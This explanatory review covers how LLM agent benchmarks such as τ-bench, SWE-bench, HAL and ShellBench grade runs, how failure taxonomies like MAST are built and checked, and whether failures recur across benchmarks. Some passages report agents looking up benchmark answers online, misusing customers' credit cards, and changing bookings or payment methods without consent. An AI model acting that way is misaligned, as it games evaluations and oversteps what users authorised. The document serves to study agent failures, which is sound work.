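# Recurring failures of LLM agents and how benchmark scores hide them

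## What an agent benchmark measures

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it stops or something stops it. People use agents to repair code, answer customers, search the web and organize files. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. It usually reduces thousands of attempts to a single success rate, the headline score, which developers and buyers use to rank systems.

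### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it accepts. The model then either writes a message to the user or issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments (say, a shell command that prints a file). After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and the basic loop contains no separate test of whether the work is finished.

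Many agents also write out some reasoning before each action. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this practice to ReAct, a 2023 scheme that alternates a written thought, an action and an observation of the result. The paper describes ReAct as still the dominant pattern.

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, tools and memory, and carries out the model's actions. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a condensed version once it passes a set length. Another harness may condense the conversation differently or offer other tools, so the same model works from different information.

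For this reason *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of model and harness together. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Averaged over models, the harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2%, while the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. The harness averages hide some large effects on individual models. For example, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 percentage points below its own mean in one harness.

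### Four runs of one task

In an invented example, a passenger asks an airline's agent to move booking K41 from 5 March to 7 March for no more than $150 in total. Two flights on 7 March have seats. The morning flight costs $130 more than the old one, and the evening flight costs $70 more. The airline also charges a $50 change fee, so only the evening flight fits the limit, at $120. The agent has four tools: `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` and `book_flight`, which makes a new reservation. The airline's written policy requires the agent to state the new flight and the full cost, and to wait for the passenger to say yes, before it changes anything.

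In a correct run, the model calls `get_booking` for K41 and reads the old flight and fare. It calls `search_flights` for 7 March, adds the fee to each price difference and rules out the morning flight at $180. It then offers the passenger the evening flight for $120. When the passenger agrees, the model calls `change_flight` with the booking and the new flight number. The tool confirms the change, and the model tells the passenger in a closing message.

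A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may act differently on the next attempt. It might get the passenger's yes and then call `book_flight`, which works as designed but leaves the passenger with two reservations. On another attempt, the model might answer the yes with a promise to make the change now, but attach no tool call. The harness treats a message without a tool call as the end of the turn, so the flight isn't changed, and the passenger leaves thinking it was. On yet another attempt, the model might find the evening flight, call `change_flight` without waiting for a yes, and tell the passenger afterwards.

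Each run leaves behind a trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls, results and final answer. An outcome-only grader ignores the trace and compares the end result with the desired one:

| Run | Bookings at the end | Grade | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | K41 on 7 March, evening | 1 | Offer, consent, change |
| Wrong tool | K41 on 5 March, plus a new booking on 7 March | 0 | `book_flight` in place of `change_flight` |
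| Early stop | K41 on 5 March | 0 | A promise with no tool call after it |
| No consent | K41 on 7 March, evening | 1 | A change before any offer or yes |

The success rate is two out of four, or 50%, although only one run did the job as the airline requires. The two failed runs both score zero, but one does more harm than the other. A duplicate booking costs the passenger money until somebody undoes it, whereas an untouched booking is a nuisance that a second request can fix. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from web benchmarks, where an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task both score zero.

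The 50% is this task's pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, its pass@1 is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark's pass@1 is the average of *c*/*n* over all tasks. If all four attempts pass on a second task, the benchmark's score becomes (0.5 + 1)/2, or 75%. (The same counts also yield pass@k and pass^k, which concern repeated attempts at one task.) In a real benchmark, Koc and colleagues ran 59 pairings of model and harness on all 100 tasks, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs. The resulting table lists GPT-6 Astra first, at 62.5%.

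### What reaches the grader

Most agent benchmarks grade a run by checking the final state of some system, running a set of tests, or having another language model apply a rubric. Some combine these methods. People can also grade runs, but this is slow and expensive.

The flight table above used a check of the final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. In it, one language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent serves that customer under a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a goal state that annotators fixed in advance and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. This method needs tasks with exactly one right ending, so the team kept rewriting the customers'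 instructions until they could find no ambiguity.

Under a state check, an agent gets no credit for its own account of events. In the early-stop run, K41 would still be on 5 March however confident the promise was. But the check doesn't cover how the agent reached the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a full reward might be "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, which is essentially what happens in the no-consent run.

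In practice, runs that score as successes apparently often contain violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had an LLM judge review three models' τ-bench runs, using the policy, the correct solution and the whole transcript. The share of successes with at least one violation ranged from 27% (GPT-5) to 78% (Mistral-Large-3, in the airline tasks). In one airline run by Kimi-K2-Thinking, the system rejected the travel certificate the customer had asked to use, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. It had also told the customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. The run still scored 1.0 because the database matched the goal.

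Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them, so false alarms are a minor concern. But their count treats a misquoted baggage allowance the same as an unauthorised charge, and reading the flagged runs doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The percentages of successes flagged are therefore better read as evidence that the benchmark overlooks many violations than as a rate of serious harm.

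A state check can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used it to get the customer a better result, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

Benchmarks usually grade code by running tests. The tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023) come from real problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing and maintaining software. After the agent edits a project's code, the grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the edit, check that the agent fixed the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which already passed, check that the edit didn't break something else. A repair must pass every test in both groups. A partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt with no valid patch therefore all count as the same failure, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs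 in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out.

Tests can accept many different solutions, unlike a comparison with one goal state, because any code that behaves correctly will pass. But they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took patches that had passed the benchmark's checks, ran them against all of the developers' available tests, and found that on average 7.8% were wrong. Tests of the finished product also don't normally check the agent's conduct. In the flight example, tests could require a single reservation, a date of 7 March and a charge of at most $150, and the run without consent would pass all three.

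A rubric suits work that has no single correct form, such as a written recommendation. It is a list of short criteria, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent's work meets each one. ShellBench grades 90 of its 100 tasks this way, using 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

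One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that determined the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. Only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely on naming the sources. The grading isn't wrong, since the request asked for the sources, but a reader who sees only the 28.6% pass rate would probably guess that the agents were bad at choosing restaurants.

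The failures a judge can catch depend on the material it receives. The ShellBench judge opens the files that the agent created or changed, so it may miss an action that leaves no trace in them. Cao and colleagues' judge had the whole transcript, so it could check whether the agent had approval. Both judges are language models. According to Anthropic, such judges can give different verdicts on the same work, cost more than grading with code, and need calibration against human graders.

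### The main families of benchmark

Function-calling benchmarks, such as the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, test whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments. Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench also require the agent to talk with a customer and follow a policy. Web and desktop benchmarks have agents operate software made for people. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum, code and map sites, and OSWorld has 369 in real desktop environments. Coding benchmarks include SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench as 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. Planning benchmarks ask for one plan that meets many conditions at once, such as the plan for a trip of several days in TravelPlanner.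 Multi-agent studies give a task to a team of agents that must divide the work and keep each other informed. There are few of these studies. Of the 27 papers that Albayaydh and colleagues gathered, two had coordination as their main subject.

### Failed tasks and failure modes

A failed task is one graded zero. A failure mode is a describable way in which a run goes wrong, such as calling a booking tool when the task needed a change tool. One often occurs without the other. The no-consent run and any run in which the agent blunders and then recovers have a failure mode but a passing grade. Kapoor and colleagues found such recoveries to be routine on two scientific programming benchmarks, SciCode and CORE-Bench, where the agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task.

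An agent can also fail a task without doing anything wrong. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests required it to be in a particular place. Anthropic advises suspecting a benchmark fault like this whenever a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle in the agent's environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though some of those failures may have had unrelated causes.

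A trace seldom shows what caused a failure. In the wrong-tool run, the harness may have described `book_flight` and `change_flight` in nearly the same words, or the model may have failed to account for the existing booking. Both would produce the same bad call, and telling them apart would require rewriting the descriptions and running the task many more times. Even naming the failure mode takes judgement. One reader might label the early stop as unfinished work and another as a false promise, so researchers who label traces report how far their labellers agree, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

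## How failed runs are read and labelled

Somebody has to read the traces to find out how often an agent calls the wrong tool or stops early. Researchers usually collect traces from several systems and ask experts to name the faults they see, without giving them a list to choose from. The experts then agree on definitions and check whether different people apply them the same way. A language model then labels the traces that people don't have time to read.

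Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes that other researchers have since adopted. MAST describes teams of agents, but many of its modes, such as repeating a finished step, also occur in single agents.

### From traces to definitions

The team started with about 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents as programmer, reviewer and so on. In another, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as email or a music player. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and six experts spent over 20 hours each on them. The experts attached a short label to anything that looked wrong, compared each new label with the existing ones, and kept going until further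 traces produced no new kinds of fault. (Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.)

Whether 150 traces are enough depends on how finely the list divides failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes a taxonomy based on 3,211 failed traces and measures how much of it appears in smaller random samples. Samples of 50 contained all of its broader categories but only 80.8% of its 26 finest labels, and samples of 200 contained 91.9% of those labels. So 150 traces should be plenty for MAST's three categories, but its list of modes may well lack some rare ones. Misreading a tool's output, which has no mode of its own in MAST, was one of the labels that took the most traces to find.

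The obvious measure of agreement between two labellers is the share of decisions on which they give the same label, but it flatters them when a fault is rare, because two people who nearly always write "absent" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each person assigned the same number of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people check 50 runs for premature termination. Both mark it in 5 runs, neither marks it in 41, and each marks it in 2 runs where the other doesn't. They agree on 46 runs, or 92%. But each marks 7 of the 50 runs, or 14%, so they would agree by chance on 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86, or about 76%, of runs. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.67.

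Cemri and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that three experts tried the first draft of MAST on five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. The experts discussed their disagreements and merged, split and reworded the failure modes. They then scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces, averaging to the published 0.88. That is strong agreement, but it comes from ten traces, labelled by people who had just spent hours settling the definitions together.

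Outsiders might agree less. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds picked the main fault in each trace from four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two labellers. Picking one main fault is a different task from marking each fault as present or absent, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 0.62 is probably closer to what a new team should expect.

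### The 14 modes and their shares

Once the definitions were stable, Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 traces from seven systems. In the published dataset, *MAD*, every failure mode is marked as present or absent in each trace.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
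| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work without need | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent goes back to an earlier point, as if recent messages didn't exist | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
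| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's advice | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
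| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100% even though a single run can have several faults, so they are shares of all the labels that o1 assigned, not of runs. In the paper's raw counts for 400 runs with two open-source models, step repetition accounts for 327 of the 1,887 labels, or 17%, but occurs in 82% of the runs.

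Counting labels also gives the worst runs more weight. Of those 400 runs, the 200 with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, have about seven labels each, while the 200 with Qwen2.5-Coder have about two and a half. The overall shares are therefore skewed towards the kinds of failure common in the systems that failed most.

The category names can also mislead. Reasoning–action mismatch accounts for 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points under "inter-agent misalignment", although it can occur with only one agent. In the flight example, the agent promises to change the booking and then stops without making a tool call. This would count as a reasoning–action mismatch, but it would also fit premature termination, which belongs to a different category.

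The category totals also move with the choice of traces:

| Traces | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,642, from seven systems | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |
| 210, the first 30 from each configuration in an equal-sized sample of seven systems | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| 151, from five systems (first version of the paper) | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |

The full collection is uneven. ChatDev and MetaGPT supply 46% of the traces and a mathematics system called AG2 supplies another 36%, while three of the seven systems supply only 30 traces each. The totals may also depend on who did the labelling, since people labelled some of the 151 traces and o1 labelled the rest, and the published totals don't separate this effect from that of the sample. System design faults are the most common in all three samples. Coordination faults clearly outnumber checking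 faults in two samples but tie with them in the third, so the order of those two categories isn't settled for multi-agent systems.

### How far to trust a model's labels

The o1 judge received each trace along with the definitions of the modes and some examples that people had labelled. In a test against human labels, it agreed with them on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Its precision was 0.83, meaning that people shared 83% of its "present" labels. Its recall was 0.77, meaning that it found 77% of the faults that people had marked. (Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58.)

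These figures fit together only if most labels are "absent". Working backwards from them, people must have marked a fault in roughly 16% of decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, that gives:

| | People: present | People: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: present** | 120 | 24 |
| **Judge: absent** | 36 | 820 |

The judge and the people agree on 940 decisions, but in 820 of these both found no fault. A judge that wrote "absent" every time would agree with people 84% of the time, and its kappa would be zero. For o1, the agreement expected by chance is about 74%, which gives a kappa of 0.76, matching the published value to within rounding.

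The test was also small. In the first version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues say in one place that it covered ten traces and in another that it used the third round of human labels, which covered five. The judge checked each trace for 14 modes, so it made either 70 or 140 decisions, and people would have marked only about 11 to 22 faults. Finding or missing one more fault would change the recall by 5 to 9 percentage points.

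The judge's misses and false alarms partly cancel in the total, so it marks 144 faults where people mark 156. They may not cancel at all for a single mode. If the error rates in the table above applied to every mode, a fault present in 60% of runs would be labelled in about 47%, because the judge misses nearly a quarter of the cases. A fault present in 2% of runs would be labelled in 4.3%, and almost two-thirds of those labels would be false alarms.

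The judge's error rates evidently differ between failure modes. In the 400 runs with open-source models, the o1 judge reported information withholding only twice, whereas the average false-alarm rate alone would have produced about 11 reports. Correcting the published shares would require comparing the judge's labels with human labels separately for each mode.

Changing the judge can also change the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges still disagreed about the specific causes of failure. This isn't very surprising, because a final answer often contains no evidence of what went wrong earlier in the run.

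A language model that reads logs does not need to be as accurate if it only picks out things for a person to check. Kapoor and colleagues used one in this way for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using a shared harness to avoid common set-up errors. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs totalling 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text), far more than a team could read. With the model's help, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task, and agents that had misused credit cards when booking flights.

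A grader that checks only the outcome would give an answer copied from a dataset the same mark as one the agent had worked out. One confirmed example shows that agents sometimes copy answers, but not how often. Estimating the frequency requires labelling a representative sample of runs, which can be expensive. Cemri and colleagues paid an average of about $1.80 per trace for o1's labels. At that price, labelling all of HAL's runs would have cost about as much as running them.

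### Finding the step that went wrong

Somebody repairing an agent needs to know where a run went wrong as well as how. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the mistake to be found the "decisive error". A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. The steps before the mistake stay as they were, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

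In the flight example, suppose the agent adds up the evening fare wrongly, notices and corrects the sum, and then calls `book_flight` instead of `change_flight`. The decisive error is the wrong tool call, because correcting it would have prevented the duplicate booking and getting the sum right the first time would not. The definition leaves some room for judgement about the later steps, since almost any early mistake will look decisive if the imagined repair also fixes every later slip.

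Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks were real-world questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying which agent and step were responsible for each of 184 failures, an average of about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed.

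The team then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Averaged over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
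| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it located the faulty step less often this way than random guessing would have. Even the best method located the step only slightly more often than random guessing. Accuracy was lower on long logs, and it was close to zero for all three methods on Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

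The methods were more useful across many logs than on a single one. All three identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault in Magentic-One, which matched the experts' labels. A developer could therefore use them to choose which agent to work on, but not to find the faulty line in a particular log.

Who&When asks for one decisive error per run, while *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asks model judges to find every error and give its category and location. Four people with experience of software and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces. The traces came from a team of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark and a single agent repairing code from SWE-bench. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. The full SWE-bench traces were too long for three of the eight models.

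About 42% of the errors in TRAIL were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. That isn't a natural rate, because the team had given the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke mistakes.

People can agree on a step much more often than these judges found the right one. In *Repair or Resample?*, three labellers looked for the earliest point in each trace where a repair could have been applied. All three chose the same point in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. These traces differed from the ones the judges read, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the high agreement suggests that the judges' poor scores weren't just a result of vague questions. The judges in Who&When and TRAIL were models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

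### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the fault caused the failure. A fault that appears in most failed runs may be just as common in successful ones, so researchers need to label both. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes this comparison, using MAST as the list of faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Somebody who read only the failed runs would have thought repetition was the bigger problem, although much of it was probably ordinary exploration. Incorrect verification was also much more common in failed runs than in successful ones with Kimi K2 (83% against 43%) and GPT-OSS-120B (94% against 50%).

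Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. Two modes, unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding, appeared only in failed runs, and they call these "critical bugs". But the percentages imply that the comparison covered just 38 failed and 22 successful runs, which is too few to support that conclusion. The first mode appeared in four failures and the second in two. If four of the 60 runs had a fault at random, all four would be failures about 15% of the time. For two runs, the chance is about 40%. Disobeying the task specification was more common in MetaGPT's successes (four of 12) than in its failures (three of 18), but the sample is also too small to show that it helps.

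Even in a large sample, a wide gap between failed and successful runs can have other explanations. Hard tasks tend to produce longer runs, which give an agent more opportunities for every kind of fault. Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task removes much of this problem. An agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has verified incorrectly almost by definition, so the label "incorrect verification" may describe the failure without explaining where the wrong answer came from. A more direct test is to correct the suspected fault, rerun the task several times from that point, and see whether the success rate rises.

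## Evidence that the same failures recur in unrelated benchmarks

Several researchers claim that similar failures appear in benchmarks with different tasks, tools, graders and authors. If they are right, a developer who sees an agent guess at missing information in a coding task should watch for the same fault in customer service tasks. The claim can hold even if a given kind of failure is common on one benchmark and rare on another.

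The claim that the same failures recur across unrelated benchmarks would be weaker if a failure appeared on only one benchmark or in only one harness, or if two studies used similar names for different faults. A pattern might also come from the choice of tasks, as seems to have happened at least once. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which Mehtiyev and Assunção re-examined the common finding that longer runs fail more often. The relationship reversed when they accounted for task difficulty.

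### Sixty categories in six clusters

The broadest evidence of recurrence comes from a synthesis of 27 papers that Albayaydh and colleagues at Oxford published in July 2026. The papers date from 2023 to 2026 and cover 19 named benchmarks. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a benchmark with a quantitative analysis of errors, present a list of failure modes based on hand-labelled traces with a measure of agreement, or investigate whether an existing benchmark measures what it should. They excluded papers that reported only a score, product announcements without a technical report, and work on subjects such as robotics.

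These rules make sense for a catalogue of failures, but they favour papers whose authors looked for failures. The synthesis therefore can't show how often a given failure would appear in a benchmark picked at random.

The team listed all the error categories in the papers, more than sixty, and grouped those that seemed to overlap. They kept splitting and merging the groups until each matched a different stage of an agent's work. This produced six clusters: faulty tool calls, plans that break constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to. The last is a fault in the test, which leaves five clusters of agent failures.

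Some of the merging is doubtful. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark that sorts tool-use errors into seven types, has a category for calls to functions that don't exist. Albayaydh and colleagues merged this with a Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard category for making the wrong number of calls, which is a different mistake. They also matched MAST's verification failures partly to their cluster on faulty benchmarks, but an agent that doesn't check its own work has little in common with a benchmark that has weak tests.

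The team describe their work as a narrative review without a pre-registered protocol, and they didn't rerun any of the experiments. They accept that others might draw the cluster boundaries differently. They think the best support for the clusters is that separate groups of annotators arrived at similar distinctions. This argument is partly circular because they built the clusters from those groups' categories, so ToolScan's error types, for example, were bound to fit. The support is also uneven, since the paper's results table lists only MAST for coordination failures.

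### Applying one list to many runs

A more direct test is to label runs from several benchmarks with the same set of definitions. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) analysed about 10,000 runs from τ²-bench, the Berkeley leaderboard, ACEBench and ALFWorld, using seven models (GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-3.3-70B and three sizes of Qwen3). It divides failures into those in planning and action, in monitoring progress, and in evaluating the outcome, and links each type to skills such as keeping track of the current state or following a policy.

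They report that certain patterns recur across both benchmarks and model families. This is close to the evidence the claim needs, since different groups built the benchmarks and one set of definitions covers them all. But the benchmarks overlap in what they test. Three of the four mainly test the use of software functions, while ALFWorld sets household tasks in a simulated world described in text. The finding also doesn't cover how often each pattern occurs.

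Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, gives more detail about individual mistakes. He used KAMI, a benchmark of office-style tasks from his employer, Kamiwaza AI, and read 30 runs of each of ten scenarios by three models, or 900 runs in all. The agents had to create files, extract lines of text, and answer questions from databases and from CSV files (tables stored as plain text). Every run used the same harness, with 29 tools and a limit of 20 rounds. These are the numbers of successful runs in five of the scenarios and overall:

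| Scenario | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions, one CSV file | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| One question, one relevant CSV file among four | 2 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Six questions, four CSV files | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Six questions, a database | 5 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| One question, a database with three irrelevant tables | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
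| All ten scenarios | 146 of 300 | 217 of 300 | 261 of 300 |

Roig groups the failures into four patterns, one of which is acting before looking. For example, Granite repeatedly queried a table called `orders` without first listing the tables, although the real name was `enterprise_orders`. A wrong table name produces an error message that can help the agent recover, but a wrong filter value doesn't. When Granite guessed that a region's code was "SW", the query ran normally and returned a false zero. DeepSeek's ten failures on the six-question CSV scenario also came from filtering the data before looking at enough of it.

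Another failure is substituting a similar entity for a missing one. Some questions were about a company that wasn't in the database, so the right answer was zero. DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes picked a company with a similar name and reported its figures instead. Roig doesn't report this for Granite.

Roig also describes agents being misled by distractors (irrelevant files or tables). In the database scenario with three irrelevant tables, all three models sometimes multiplied the order amount by a base price from one of those tables, although the order amount was already the revenue they needed. This mistake accounts for all ten of DeepSeek's failures there. However, the first two rows of the table show almost the same success rates with and without three irrelevant CSV files, although the questions also differed. Maverick also made a similar pricing mistake in a scenario where every table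 was needed. A column that looks useful may therefore mislead agents more than the amount of irrelevant data does.

The remaining pattern is breaking down under load, which covers malformed tool calls and endless repetition. In one run, Granite left out a closing bracket and failed to fix the call in 19 further attempts. Maverick produced repetitive text in 14 of its 28 failures on the six-question CSV scenario. Roig found no clear trigger in those runs, so "load" is a guess about the cause.

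The four patterns don't cover every failure. Granite failed 87 of its 90 runs on CSV files, usually because it estimated the totals from reading the data instead of calculating them with Python. Those runs account for more than half of its 154 failures, but this mistake doesn't clearly fit any of the patterns, so a model's most common failure isn't necessarily one that recurs across models.

Roig's study shows similar mistakes across different models and kinds of task, but all the runs come from one benchmark and one harness, so it can't show that the mistakes recur in unrelated benchmarks. He also doesn't report how often a second reader would agree with his labels.

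### How closely the lists match

The next table compares the categories in these works with those in MAST and ToolScan. "Loose" marks a match that holds only if one of the categories is read broadly, and a dash means no clear counterpart.

| Failure | Albayaydh and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Roig | MAST | *ToolScan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Tool calls | Planning and action (loose) | Breaking down under load | – | Invalid format |
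| Guessing a name or value | Tool calls; safety | Planning and action (loose) | Acting before looking | Failure to ask for clarification (loose) | Wrong function name, argument name or value (loose) |
| Breaking a stated requirement | Planning | Planning and action (loose) | Substituting for missing entities (loose) | Disobeying the task specification | – |
| Losing track in a long run | Long tasks | Monitoring (loose) | Breaking down under load (loose) | Step repetition; loss of conversation history | Repeated calls (loose) |
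| Using irrelevant information | Long tasks (loose) | – | Being misled by distractors | Task derailment (loose) | – |
| Failing to check the result | Coordination; faulty benchmarks (both loose) | Outcome evaluation | – | No, incomplete or incorrect verification | – |
| Miscommunication in a team | Coordination | – | – | Most inter-agent modes | – |

No failure has a close match in all five lists. The Oxford column matches the others best, but Albayaydh and colleagues drew on both MAST and ToolScan, so those matches are weak evidence of recurrence. Without that column, only two close matches remain. Roig and ToolScan both include malformed tool calls, and TRACE and MAST both include failing to check the result.

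Many of the gaps reflect what each team could observe. Roig tested single agents, so he couldn't have found miscommunication between agents. ToolScan classifies tool calls by their form, so it can record a wrong argument value but not whether the agent guessed it.

Studies of the same activity agree more closely. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), another benchmark of tool use, based its categories on its own observations of models. Like ToolScan, it has separate categories for calling a tool that doesn't exist, using the wrong argument names and supplying the wrong values. These categories are narrow enough for the agreement to count as evidence that the same failures recur. Even so, CRITICTOOL classifies a missing required argument as an error in argument names, while ToolScan classifies it as an error in argument values.

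### Other explanations for the agreement

Different benchmarks often test the same few models. For example, the failure rates that Cemri and colleagues give for six multi-agent systems all come from GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. Failures that recur across such benchmarks may be specific to one generation of models rather than common to agents in general. TRACE includes models from several developers, which reduces this concern, but those developers may train their models in similar ways.

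A shared style of harness or prompt could have a similar effect. Roig's harness allowed one tool call per round, but an accidental edit had removed this rule from the prompt. In most of its runs, Maverick therefore got errors until it worked out the rule. Instructions can matter even more. Granite's successes on one question rose from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30 when the prompt included an instruction to start by inspecting the database's structure. DeepSeek's average on the six-question database scenario rose from 53% to 88% with instructions to inspect the database and to answer zero for missing companies. Some failures may therefore recur because benchmarks leave out the same instructions. The failures are still real, since people leave out such instructions too, but these results suggest that some are easy to prevent.

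Some failures can't occur in certain designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It compares failures in this setting with MAST's and marks each as shared, more acute, changed in meaning or new. Three MAST modes have no counterpart because they assume that the agents share one process. One of these is step repetition, the most common label in MAST's data.

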